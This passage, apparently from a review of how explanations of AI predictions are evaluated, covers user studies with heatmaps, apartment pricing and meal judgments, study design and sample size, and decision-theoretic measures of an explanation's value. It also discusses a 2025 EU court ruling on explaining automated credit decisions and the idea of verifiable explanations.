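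| Kit foxes and red foxes, with half the model's answers wrong | 1.00 | 0.94 |

On the husky task, people who had studied heatmaps from GradCAM, a popular algorithm, correctly predicted 84% of the model's answers in the last round, compared with 63% for people who had seen no heatmaps. On the fox task, no heatmap helped. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model but not which features of those parts mattered. The neurosurgeons made much the same complaint. When a heatmap highlights the snow behind a wolf, people can tell what the model is using, but a highlighted ear doesn't show them how the model distinguishes two species with similar ears. In their data, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

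### Good predictions, no better decisions

For a doctor, grading a tumour correctly matters more than predicting the network's output. Accuracy is an incomplete measure of a doctor's decisions because it treats all errors alike. Suppose surgeons grade 200 scans with each of two displays and make 20 errors both times. With the first display they miss 15 high-grade tumours and raise 5 false alarms, and with the second they miss 5 and raise 15. Accuracy is 90% with both, but if a missed tumour does ten times the harm of a false alarm, the total harm equals that of 155 false alarms with the first display and 65 with the second. Researchers should also record the time per decision, since an explanation that adds two minutes to every scan needs to bring a benefit that justifies the delay.

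In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured predictions and decisions in the same people. Across four experiments, 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight features, and workers either saw its formula or didn't. The two-feature formula added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. All versions of the model gave the same predictions for the apartments in the main comparisons, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation. Another group estimated prices without a model.

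For each apartment, participants first guessed the model's price, then saw it, then gave their own estimate of what the apartment had sold for. Those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's price, so this presentation would have ranked first in an evaluation that used only a prediction task. Yet their own estimates followed the model no more closely than those of people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model were more accurate than those without one, but on average the model alone was more accurate than both.

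Seeing the formula made people worse at correcting a large error by the model. The model priced one invented apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not. The same happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to the US average.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd layout. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and the difference disappeared. In a fourth, the difference returned, but it essentially vanished when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Information overload is a plausible explanation, but the third experiment also removed another possible cause. In the first two experiments, people who could predict the model well had its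 inflated price in mind when they gave their own estimate.

### The same explanations in two experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared ways of presenting one simple formula. Buçinca and colleagues asked whether prediction tasks and ratings would favour the same kind of explanation as real decisions. Their experiments used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was wrong on 6 of the 24 meals.

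The AI gave two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of plates that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. Either could expose an error. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate sauce for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the four photographs showed fries. In another it listed avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

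In the first experiment, 183 Mechanical Turk workers saw each plate, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. The explanations were photographs for half of the plates and lists of ingredients for the other half. Participants predicted 64% of the answers correctly with either kind. When the explanation contained errors, accuracy fell to 40% with photographs and 41% with ingredients. Participants trusted the AI slightly more when it showed photographs (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale), and 62% preferred photographs. They found the ingredient lists more demanding.

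In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw its recommendation alone and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations, again using both kinds. This time the preferences went the other way. The ingredient lists earned more trust (3.68 against 3.44), and 63% preferred them. But people decided as follows:

| Explanation | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
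|---|---|---|
| Similar photographs | 78% | 63% |
| Ingredient list | 81% | 48% |

The difference was significant in the second column but not in the first. People preferred the explanation with which they caught fewer of the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

They conclude that neither prediction tasks nor ratings predict real decisions. Their evidence against ratings is strong, because the people who made the decisions preferred the less helpful explanation. The evidence on prediction tasks is more mixed. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation in either experiment, so on that measure the prediction task matched the real decisions. But it did not reveal the difference that appeared when the AI was wrong. People doing the prediction task also happened to prefer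 the photographs, which did help more with errors, but with only two explanations to compare, this agreement could easily be luck.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, so they liked the one that was easier to study. When judging a meal, they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, and they may have done this more often with the demanding ingredient lists. A small follow-up supports this account. Eleven people did the decision task in person while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the photographs, as in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made people think harder about them. If so, a standard interview technique can change the behaviour researchers want to observe. However, none of these experiments directly measured how much attention people paid to the explanations.

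### The comparisons a study needs

The second experiment also shows why a study needs several comparison groups, or arms. A complete study would have five, and Buçinca and colleagues provide results for four of them:

| Arm | Correct answers | What nobody can conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 46% | Whether the AI's advice helps at all |
| AI alone | 75% | Whether the person adds anything to the AI |
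| AI advice without explanation | 68% | Whether a benefit comes from the explanation or only from the advice |
| AI advice with its confidence | Not tested | Whether a single number would help as much as the explanation |
| AI advice with explanation | 74% | Whether the explanation helps |

Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points with the AI's advice alone and by another 6 with explanations added. A study with only the first and last arms would have shown only the total gain of 28 points. The result for the AI alone also shows that people who copied every recommendation would have done about as well as people who read the explanations.

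The confidence arm matters because most classifiers already produce a confidence score, so showing it takes almost no extra work. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) compared such scores with five heatmap methods. Its 139 participants, many of them students or graduates, saw a photograph, its correct label and an explanation, and judged whether a hidden model had classified the photograph correctly. The model was wrong half the time, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants were right in 70% of cases when they saw how strongly the model favoured each of its top three answers. They were right in 60% of cases with the best heatmap and between 53% and 58% with the other four.

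This was still a proxy task, since users making real decisions aren't given the correct label. The scores may also be less useful for models that are confidently wrong. But a study that compares a heatmap only with no explanation could show that the heatmap helps without revealing that a plain number would help more.

Adding a study arm with an uninformative explanation, as Colin and colleagues did, makes sense where the budget allows. If people do equally well with a heatmap that doesn't depend on the model, the benefit cannot come from information about the model in the real heatmap.

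### Participants, pay, errors and sample size

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid participants a flat $2.50 in their first experiment, and Buçinca and colleagues paid $5 for the decision task. A participant who accepted every recommendation earned as much as one who checked each one. Bonuses for correct answers would make the situation more realistic, but participants might still be tempted to save effort. Buçinca and colleagues cite research showing that people also take mental shortcuts in medical diagnosis, where the stakes are much higher.

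Online studies also attract careless participants. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 28 of 313 people, mostly through attention checks such as asking what colour the sky is, while Colin and colleagues based their three main analyses on 723 of the 1,150 people who supplied data. Such checks screen out inattentive people but don't ensure that the rest have expertise. People who judged the meals without an AI were right 46% of the time on a yes-or-no question, no better than chance, so participants had little knowledge with which to check the AI's recommendation. A dietitian might catch most of the errors with either explanation, or with none. The meal experiments are therefore better evidence about the patient reading a diabetes forecast than about the neurosurgeon reading a scan.

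The share of AI errors in a study can decide which explanation wins. If q is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, the results of Buçinca and colleagues give these overall accuracies:

photographs: 0.78(1 − q) + 0.63q

ingredients: 0.81(1 − q) + 0.48q

The two are equal at q = 1/6, or about 17%. The photographs would score higher, by 70.5% to 64.5%, if the AI were wrong half the time, but the ingredient lists would score higher, by 77.7% to 76.5%, if it were wrong 10% of the time. This calculation assumes that people behave the same way at every error rate, which is doubtful, because they may check more when they notice frequent errors. It also assumes that the small difference for correct advice is real. Even so, researchers cannot directly use a study in which the model is wrong half the time, like those of Hase and Bansal and of Labarta and colleagues, to choose a display for a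 network that is right 90% of the time. They can reduce the problem by reporting results for right and wrong advice separately.

Sample size is a common weakness too. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 68% to 74% correct, at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.68 × 0.32 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 0.06² ≈ 890 decisions per arm.

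If each person makes 24 decisions, this comes to about 37 people per arm, assuming every decision is independent. But someone who knows a lot about food will do well on most plates, so their answers are correlated. If that correlation is 0.1, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 23 × 0.1 = 3.3, to just over 120 people per arm.

Buçinca and colleagues had 19 people in the group without explanations and 65 in the group with them. They tested the 6-point benefit by treating the 2,016 answers from these 84 people as independent observations, so the reported p-value of 0.02 probably overstates the evidence. Their comparison of the two kinds of explanation is more reliable, because it treated each person as one observation and compared that person's results under both kinds. Testing the same people in both conditions is especially useful when participants are scarce, as neurosurgeons are, provided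 that half start with each condition so that practice doesn't favour either.

### Simulated users and reusable designs

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), by Chen and colleagues, proposes reducing the number of tests with people by first screening explanations with an algorithm that stands in for the person. In the glioma case, a researcher could record what the surgeon would see on each screen (the scan, the suggested grade and the heatmap) and whether the suggested grade was right. An algorithm would learn from some of these records to tell right grades from wrong ones, and the researcher would test it on the rest. If the algorithm does no better with the heatmaps than without them, the heatmaps may contain little useful information for this purpose, and the researcher can test a different explanation with the surgeons instead.

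A good result in such a screening is much weaker evidence. It suggests that the information is on the screen, but people may not notice or use it. In the apartment experiments, for example, the screen with the formula contained everything on the screen without it, so a well-trained algorithm should do at least as well with the formula, because it can ignore the formula if it does not help. People could not ignore it so easily and corrected fewer large errors. Screening can also reject an explanation that would help a surgeon, who knows anatomy that an algorithm would not learn from a few hundred scans.

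Replacing the trained algorithm with a language model that simulates the participant would not remove these doubts. Researchers would first have to check that the model makes the same mistakes as people, for example by repeating the apartment experiments with it.

Reusing studies also saves money. Stumpf and colleagues describe a field with few replications and little agreement on what to measure. One speaker at the seminar had found nearly 250 proposed properties of explainable AI systems across 160 publications. Participants suggested checking that an explanation is faithful to the model before studying it with people. They also recommended starting from what users need to know. This may be what the system did, why it did it or what it will do next, and a prediction task suits the last of these.

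Colin and colleagues released their data and software so that others could test more methods, at an estimated cost of about $50 per task. Because each participant sees only one condition, a researcher can recruit a single new group and compare it with the groups already tested. The comparison may be less reliable if people recruited years later know more about AI or take the task less seriously. Repeating the condition without explanations with new participants would show whether this has happened.

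## What an explanation is worth to the person who decides

User studies are expensive, so it helps to know beforehand whether an explanation could improve a decision. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) use statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to define the value of an explanation as the expected improvement it brings in a stated task. A researcher who adopts this definition has to say which decision the explanation is for, who makes that decision and what counts as a good outcome.

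### The value of information

A decision problem has a set of possible states s (the patient has the disease or does not), a set of actions a, a payoff u(a, s) for each combination of action and state, and a probability for each state. A signal v is anything the person observes before choosing an action. For the neurosurgeon, the signals are the scan, the network's suggested grade and the heatmap.

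Without a signal, the best policy is to find the action with the highest average payoff and take it every time:

R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)].

With a signal, the person can choose a different action for each value of v:

R_V = E_v[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v] ].

The value of information is Δ = R_V − R₀. It is never negative, because an ideal reasoner can ignore a useless signal. R_V is also the most that anyone could achieve on average with the same signals.

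Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical doctor who decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not doing one scores 0.5. The reported gain from the information is about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline R₀. The estimate uses real patients' chest X-rays from a public hospital dataset and counts a patient as diseased if blood tests point to a heart problem.

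To see how a gain of this size can arise, suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The X-ray looks suspicious in 400 patients, 320 of whom have the disease, and clear in the other 600, 80 of whom have it.

| What the doctor knows | Best policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only that 40% of patients are ill | Biopsy nobody | 0.50 |
| Whether each X-ray looks suspicious | Biopsy the suspicious group | 0.62 |
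| Exactly who is ill | Biopsy those patients | 0.70 |

The X-ray is worth 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12, and even perfect knowledge would be worth only 0.20.

The result depends heavily on the payoffs. In this example, not doing a biopsy on a sick patient earns 0.5, the same as not doing one on a healthy patient, presumably because nobody finds out whether a patient who has no biopsy is sick. Most doctors would count a missed disease as a bad outcome. If a missed disease earned 0, the best policy without the X-ray would be to biopsy everyone, for an average of 0.40. With the X-ray the average would be 0.58, so the same X-ray would be worth 0.18.

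A signal can also be informative without improving the decision. If leaving any patient alone were worth only 0.1, a biopsy would be the better choice whenever the chance of disease exceeded 10%. The chance is 13% even among patients with clear X-rays, so the doctor would biopsy everyone, whatever the X-ray showed.

When people disagree about the payoffs, Hullman and colleagues suggest calculating the value at every threshold where a decision-maker might switch actions, and taking the lowest result. Over the full range from 0 to 1, the lowest value is always zero, because someone with a threshold of 0 would biopsy every patient regardless. Researchers would therefore have to limit the range to thresholds that a reasonable doctor might hold.

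### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Proposition 1 in the paper concerns a person who sees the model's inputs x, its prediction ŷ and an explanation z. If an algorithm computes z from x and ŷ alone, then

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ),

so the explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner.

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that a signal is never worth more than another signal from which one could compute it. Anyone who has x and ŷ can compute z, so adding z cannot raise the best expected payoff. It cannot lower the payoff either, because an ideal reasoner can ignore z. Since p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ), the best action stays the same. Random elements, such as the sampling in LIME, do not change this result as long as they are unrelated to the patient's condition.

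The ideal reasoner in the proposition already knows how often each possible scan occurs with each tumour grade. Such a reasoner would gain nothing from the model's prediction either, since the model computes ŷ from x. No surgeon knows this much, so the proposition does not prove that explanations are useless to surgeons. It does imply that anyone who expects a heatmap to help must believe that surgeons miss some of the information in the scan, and should be able to say what they miss and how the heatmap supplies it.

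Hullman and colleagues describe two reasons people make worse decisions than they could. A misinformed person effectively receives a blurred version of the inputs, like a radiologist who overlooks a faint rim around a tumour. An explanation can help the radiologist if it is easier to link to the disease than the raw image is. A misoptimising person reads the inputs correctly but does not always choose the best action, perhaps because time is short. The paper models this person as more likely to choose better actions, but not certain to choose the best one.

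The second kind of person can use the explanation to decide when to accept the model's answer. They compare the highlighted features with the ones they would use, and lean towards the model when the two match. Because they are judging plausibility, this improves their decisions only if plausible explanations accompany right answers more often than wrong ones, which is what the verifiability score measures.

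### When the person cannot see or interpret the inputs

Proposition 1 assumes that the person sees every input the model uses. If some inputs are hidden from the person, an explanation can be valuable even to an ideal reasoner. Suppose a model flags patients when either of two blood tests is high, and the doctor sees only the flag. Half of the flags come from test A, and 90% of those patients have the disease. The other half come from test B, and 30% of those patients have it.

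With the original biopsy payoffs, a doctor who sees only the flag knows the patient has a 60% chance of disease, so the doctor biopsies every flagged patient, for an average payoff of 0.60. An explanation that names the test lets the doctor biopsy only the first group, which raises the average to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, so the explanation is worth 0.10. Showing the doctor the test results would be worth at least as much, so displaying the inputs is probably the first thing to try in such a case.

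Doctors may also have information that is not in the model's inputs, such as what the patient said that morning. They may then perform better than R_X, which is the upper limit for someone who relies on those inputs alone. The extra information does not make the explanation any more valuable to an ideal reasoner, because x and ŷ still determine the explanation.

A person who can see the inputs but has no idea how they relate to the outcome has no basis for judging either the prediction or the explanation. The participant in the EUCA interviews who thought that judging a diabetes forecast would take medical training was close to this position. According to Hullman and colleagues, an explanation can help such a person only if it gives direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Feature weights and heatmaps usually don't, which is another reason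 for user studies to include a group that sees the model's confidence.

### Three values and how to estimate them

Hullman and colleagues define three quantities. In the table, H is the judgment a person makes without the AI, and B is the average payoff real people achieve.

| Value | Definition | What a researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R_X − R₀ | Cases with inputs and confirmed outcomes |
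| Human-complementary | R_{H,X} − R_H | The same cases with people's unaided judgments |
| Behavioural | B with the explanation − B without it | An experiment with real decision-makers |

The theoretic value is the most an ideal reasoner could gain by using the inputs instead of always taking the best fixed action. If it is small compared with R₀, telling cases apart gains little, and a user study is hard to justify. The human-complementary value is the part of the theoretic value that people's own judgments do not already capture.

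An earlier version of the paper estimates both for someone pricing houses, who knows each house's year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material. These features reduce the ideal reasoner's average percentage error by 24.2 points (95% confidence interval 22.4 to 26.1) compared with giving every house the same price. If the ideal reasoner already has a human estimate of the price, adding the features reduces the error by only 9 points (8.1 to 9.9). This reduction is less than half as large because the human estimates already reflect much of what the features reveal.

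Neither formula contains the explanation, so a careful heatmap and a random one receive the same theoretic value for the same inputs. The calculation can help a researcher decide whether a task is worth studying, but not which of two heatmaps to choose. The researcher could instead calculate what an ideal reasoner would gain from seeing each heatmap alone, although this would miss any help a heatmap gives by drawing attention to something in the scan.

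Estimating R_X for images is also difficult. No two scans are identical, so each appears in the dataset only once, with one outcome. An "ideal reasoner" that had memorised the dataset would be right every time. To avoid this, Hullman and colleagues group similar cases into clusters and use the share of patients with the disease in each cluster. A search algorithm picks the number of clusters that gives the highest score, as long as performance on the data used for the estimate is only slightly better than on held-out data, usually by less than 0.01.

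The clusters weaken the guarantee that nobody can beat the ideal reasoner. A surgeon who sees the full scan has more information than a reasoner who knows only which of 100 clusters the scan belongs to. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge this and say that participants in a user study should see the clustered version too. That is feasible for a few facts about a house, but it is hard to imagine a neurosurgeon grading a cluster of scans. A low estimate may also mean only that the clusters were too crude, so abandoning a promising explanation on this evidence alone seems unwise.

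The human-complementary value also assumes that people's judgments eventually reveal everything they know, but a yes-or-no answer reveals less. Two doctors may both decide against a biopsy when one is nearly certain that the patient is healthy and the other is almost undecided. If the researcher records only the decision, the ideal reasoner starts with less information than the doctors have, and the estimate of what the X-ray could add will probably be too high. Asking the doctors for a probability would reduce the problem.

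The behavioural value is the effect that user studies measure, such as the gain in accuracy when Buçinca and colleagues added explanations to an AI's advice about meals. It can be negative, because an explanation can distract or mislead people but not an ideal reasoner. It can also exceed the theoretic value. In the invented biopsy example, doctors who perform too many biopsies might earn 0.45, which is worse than never performing one. If an explanation raises that to 0.60, its behavioural value is 0.15, although the X-ray is worth only 0.12 to an ideal reasoner.

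A behavioural value is easier to interpret next to the other two. If a user study finds that surgeons improve by 0.01, the study alone cannot show how much more they could improve. If the human-complementary value is 0.10, most of the potential remains and a better display might capture some of it, but if it is only 0.012, redesigning the display is probably a waste of time.

### Decision support and mechanistic interpretability

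Hullman and colleagues apply the framework to decision support for diagnosing heart disease from chest X-rays, spotting deceptive reviews, and telling positive reviews from negative ones. For the deceptive reviews, they compare explanations that use similar examples, a heatmap of the ten words with the largest weights in the model, and a control that highlights ten random words. For the positive and negative reviews, they use predictions, explanations and human decisions from an earlier experiment.

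The gain of 0.12 in the heart disease task shows that the X-rays contain usable information, but not that any of the explanations helped a doctor. The "human" decisions in this task came from a program that applied rules to eight findings in the radiologists' reports, such as an enlarged heart. The human-complementary value therefore measures what the images add to that program's decisions. A real cardiologist might learn more from the same report or already know the patient, so the images might add less to their decisions.

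The paper also covers mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. In its example, an auditor must decide whether a language model was trained on toxic online comments. Hullman and colleagues trained one model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test prompt, they had one of the models, picked at random, continue the text. The auditor sees the prompt and the continuation, and scores 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one. If both models come up equally often, an auditor who always gives the same answer will be right half the time, so R₀ = 0.5.

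The explanations in this task came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called features. This one had 8,192 hidden units. A language model, Qwen3-14B, described in a sentence or two what the texts that strongly activated a feature had in common. The auditor received descriptions of one to five of the most important features.

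The task is a useful addition because it replaces the vague aim of understanding what goes on inside a model with a question that has a right answer. Hullman and colleagues make a similar point about tools that show developers which concepts a model has learned. A researcher could reward a developer for naming those concepts or for improving the model's performance afterwards, and they consider the second a more compelling demonstration.

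It is also a case where Proposition 1 may not apply, because the proposition assumes a fixed model and here the auditor doesn't know which model produced the text. If the features come from the audited model's internal activity, they can contain information that is not in the prompt or the continuation, and an ideal auditor could benefit from it.

However, the auditor was also Qwen3-14B, prompted to answer yes or no, so the experiment cannot show how much the features would help a human auditor. The model's descriptions might suit the same model better than they would suit a person. Also, only the prompt with the features cast the model as a security analyst and told it to consider them, so a difference in accuracy could come partly from the wording. A cleaner test would use human auditors and give them the same instructions in both conditions.

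### Utility for a stated goal

Jin and colleagues also want to judge explanations by their usefulness, but they doubt that a single utility function can summarise it, because people look at explanations for different reasons. They separate the explanation goal, such as verifying the AI's suggestion or detecting bias, from the decision task, such as grading a tumour. Some goals are steps towards a decision. For example, a surgeon checks the suggested grade before settling on one, and an explanation might help with the check without improving the final grade.

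They propose measuring how well an explanation serves a goal either by asking users or by comparing what users find with the truth, for example by the share of AI errors they catch or hidden biases they detect. For the decision task, the measure is how well the person and the AI perform together. User ratings were misleading in the meal experiments, so comparing users' findings with the truth seems better wherever researchers know it.

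Jin and colleagues compare an explanation to a statistical test. A surgeon deciding whether to trust a suggested grade has a hypothesis, and the explanation should help to support or reject it without favouring either result. This is a good standard, and it can be extended to include error rates. The quality of a statistical test depends on how often it raises a false alarm and how often it misses a real effect. The quality of a heatmap would likewise depend on how often it looks suspicious when the answer is right and how often it looks reassuring when the answer is wrong.

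Jin and colleagues also treat experiments with people as the gold standard, but for early testing they suggest calculating how strongly an explanation's plausibility correlates with what the user wants to detect, such as the AI's errors or a biased feature. They describe two earlier attempts of this kind. Adebayo and colleagues tested three forms of explanation on five image tasks and found that the explanations revealed misleading shortcuts only some of the time. Sun and colleagues found that two of six explanation algorithms were highly sensitive to such shortcuts in a model that detects enlarged hearts on X-rays.

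The two accounts are largely compatible. Hullman and colleagues require a separate payoff function for each task, and bias detection fits their scheme easily because the model is either biased or not, and the user either raises an alarm or does not. The researcher must then also decide how much worse a missed bias is than a false alarm, which a correlation leaves out. Researchers still need the list of goals from Jin and colleagues, because the mathematics does not identify which decisions users face.

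### Criteria weighted by context

Many developers cannot run an experiment for each use of an explanation. As an easier alternative, Liao and colleagues look for a set of desirable properties whose importance depends on the context of use. They compiled twelve properties and six contexts from the literature. The contexts are improving a model, assessing what it can do, supporting a decision, adjusting a system's behaviour, learning about a subject and auditing a model.

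They then surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 end users. Each expert considered one of five applications, including medical diagnosis and hiring. The end users were Mechanical Turk workers who owned financial assets. They learned the twelve properties through short exercises about film recommendations, then considered an AI that helps with personal investments. Both groups rated how important each property would be for a person in the context they considered, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important).

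| Property of the explanation | Improving a model (experts only) | Supporting a decision | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.61 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Open about its own limitations | 4.06 | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Conveys the model's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Stable across similar cases | 4.27 | 3.88 | 3.97 |
| Easy to understand | 3.94 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Answers follow-up questions | 3.33 | 4.06 | 3.93 |
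| Complete | 3.67 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Fits what the user already knows | 3.18 | 3.43 | 3.27 |

The ratings differed significantly by context. Completeness, for example, matters much more to an auditor than to someone making a single decision. The experts' ratings did not differ significantly by type of application, but the survey had only 35 experts across five applications and could easily have missed a difference.

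The property in the last row is close to plausibility, the score that Nauta and colleagues found most often, but it ranked tenth of twelve in the overall ratings. Participants cared more about whether an explanation conveys the model's uncertainty and discloses its own limitations, and Liao and colleagues say current methods rarely support either. The high rating for uncertainty fits the decision-theoretic analysis, because the probability that an answer is right is useful even to someone who cannot judge the reasons for it.

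Experts did not always anticipate what end users want. For decision support, experts rated follow-up questions highest (4.29), while end users ranked them seventh (3.81). Across all contexts, end users gave explanations tailored to their needs a rating of 3.88, while experts gave them 3.14. Liao and colleagues suggest that end users may prefer a system that offers the right explanation without being asked, though the two groups may also have understood the terms differently.

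Liao and colleagues propose using the ratings as weights. A developer would score an explanation on each property, multiply each score by that property's weight for the context and add up the results. A display of similar examples, which is easy to understand but covers few cases, would then score well for decision support and poorly for auditing.

Suppose that, on four of the properties, similar examples score 0.4 for stability, 0.3 for completeness, 0.8 for conveying uncertainty and 0.9 for ease of understanding, and a set of rules scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5. These invented scores give weighted averages for decision support of 0.62 for the examples and 0.61 for the rules. For auditing, the averages are 0.59 and 0.63, so the order reverses. The differences are small because most ratings lie between 3 and 4.7, which makes the weights similar.

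A weighted sum also lets strength in one property offset failure in another. With all twelve weights for decision support, faithfulness contributes about 9% of the total, so an explanation that had nothing to do with the model but was perfect in every other way would still score about 91%. A minimum requirement for faithfulness would prevent this, and the weights could then help choose among the explanations that meet it.

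Liao and colleagues warn that their samples were small and that opinions may not match behaviour. The ratings are a reasonable guide to which properties a developer should examine first, but they do not measure what an explanation is worth to an investor, because nobody in the survey used one to make an investment. The payoff in the decision-theoretic definition would have to come from the investments themselves.

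### Explanations owed to the person affected

Some decisions do not fit a payoff table well. Hullman and colleagues mention choosing an unconventional start-up to invest in, where past data may be a poor guide to the future, and they accept that explanations may play a different role there. A more fundamental objection is that people are sometimes owed an explanation whether or not it improves a decision. Someone refused a loan may have a right to know why, even if the refusal was correct and the lender would not have decided otherwise.

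European law recognises such a right. On 27 February, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on the case of a customer, CK, after a mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet that found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment, and the company objected that the logic was a trade secret.

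An Austrian court found that the company had not explained enough. The company had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Clear signs also pointed to the information being false, since it suggested that she had very good credit, while the actual assessment had led to her refusal. When the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, CK went to a second court, which asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

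The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice held that this gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

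In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual example does. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. The right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so the judgment does not settle what explanation a patient is owed when a doctor makes the final decision with an AI's advice.

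A defender of the decision-theoretic account can reply that the judgment itself ties the explanation to a decision. According to the Court of Justice, the right to this information exists mainly so that people can express their view of an automated decision and contest it. Whether to contest is a choice under uncertainty. The unknown state is whether the refusal rests on a mistake, and the payoff depends on the burden of a challenge and what the person gains if it succeeds.

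Suppose a successful challenge to a refusal is worth €100 to the customer, any challenge costs €20 in time, and one refusal in ten rests on a mistake. Without an explanation, a challenge loses €10 on average, so nobody makes one. If the company lists the data it used, 12% of refused customers spot what looks like an error, and three quarters of them are right. Those who spot one gain €75 − €20 = €55 each on average by challenging, which makes the explanation worth €6.60 per refused customer. The explanation improves the customer's decision about whether to challenge the company's decision. This is consistent with Proposition 1, because customers could not see the company's data before.

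This reply works well for the purpose the Court emphasises, but it does not fully answer the objection. In the example, 88% of refused customers learn nothing they can use. By this calculation, the company has no reason to explain anything to them once it can tell which customers they are, although they hold the legal right too. A defender could add a payoff for being treated with respect, but if researchers can add such payoffs freely, they can make any explanation look valuable, and the definition no longer serves a purpose.

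It seems better to treat the duty to explain as a constraint and to use the expected benefit to choose among the explanations that satisfy it. Researchers could measure the benefit here too by putting errors into some participants' records, giving each participant a refusal based on their own record, and counting the justified and unjustified challenges that follow each kind of explanation.

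## Checking a single decision: verifiability and how to measure it

A customer who finds the wrong income in her credit record can confirm the mistake with a payslip, even if she doesn't know how to assess credit. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they allow this kind of check. They consider an explanation useful if it lets a person check the AI's answer with less effort than working out the answer alone. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer, which rarely shows whether the answer is right.

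### A path through a maze and a heatmap on a scan

Suppose an AI answers that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. A person who sees only this answer has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where a solution can take exponentially long to find but is quick to check.

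The saving depends on three numbers: the time t_s it takes to solve the maze, the time t_c it takes to check a path, and the share e of the AI's answers that are wrong. Someone who checks every path and solves only the mazes where the path fails needs, on average,

t_c + e·t_s.

If a person takes 4 minutes to solve a problem and 20 seconds to check the AI's answer, and the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the average time per problem is 20 + 0.2 × 240 = 68 seconds instead of 240. If checking also took 4 minutes, the average would be 288 seconds, and the person would do better to ignore the AI.

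A heatmap on a brain scan cannot confirm that the suggested grade is right in the way that an unbroken path confirms that the exit is reachable. Even if the red area covers the tumour, the surgeon still has to look at the tumour and judge its grade, which was the original task. A heatmap that highlights a label in the corner saves no time either, because the grade may still be correct and the surgeon has to read the scan unaided to find out.

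Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree. Even in the maze, a path can prove that an answer is right but not that it is wrong, because a path that crosses a wall does not rule out another route. Small changes to the task can also remove the benefit of the explanation. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them doesn't help much, because the person still has to find the other two routes and compare all three. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, but they have not tested this. The equivalent for a tumour might be showing the evidence for each possible grade, which a single heatmap doesn't do.

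The form of an explanation is therefore a poor guide to its value. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to check where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review does not show that the review as a whole is positive. In some cases, no explanation can let people check the decision when it is made because the outcome is not yet known, as when a judge estimates whether a defendant will reoffend.

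Fok and Weld also conclude that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. If one program finds the exit and another draws the path, the drawing is unfaithful to the first program but just as easy to check. This seems right for mazes but is less convincing for heatmaps, because a surgeon who grows suspicious of a highlighted label is drawing a conclusion about the network, and that conclusion is sound only if the network used the label.

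The maze example is consistent with Hullman and colleagues' result that an ideal reasoner who sees all the inputs gains nothing from an explanation. The path contains no information that isn't already in the maze, but it helps people because following a line is easier than searching.

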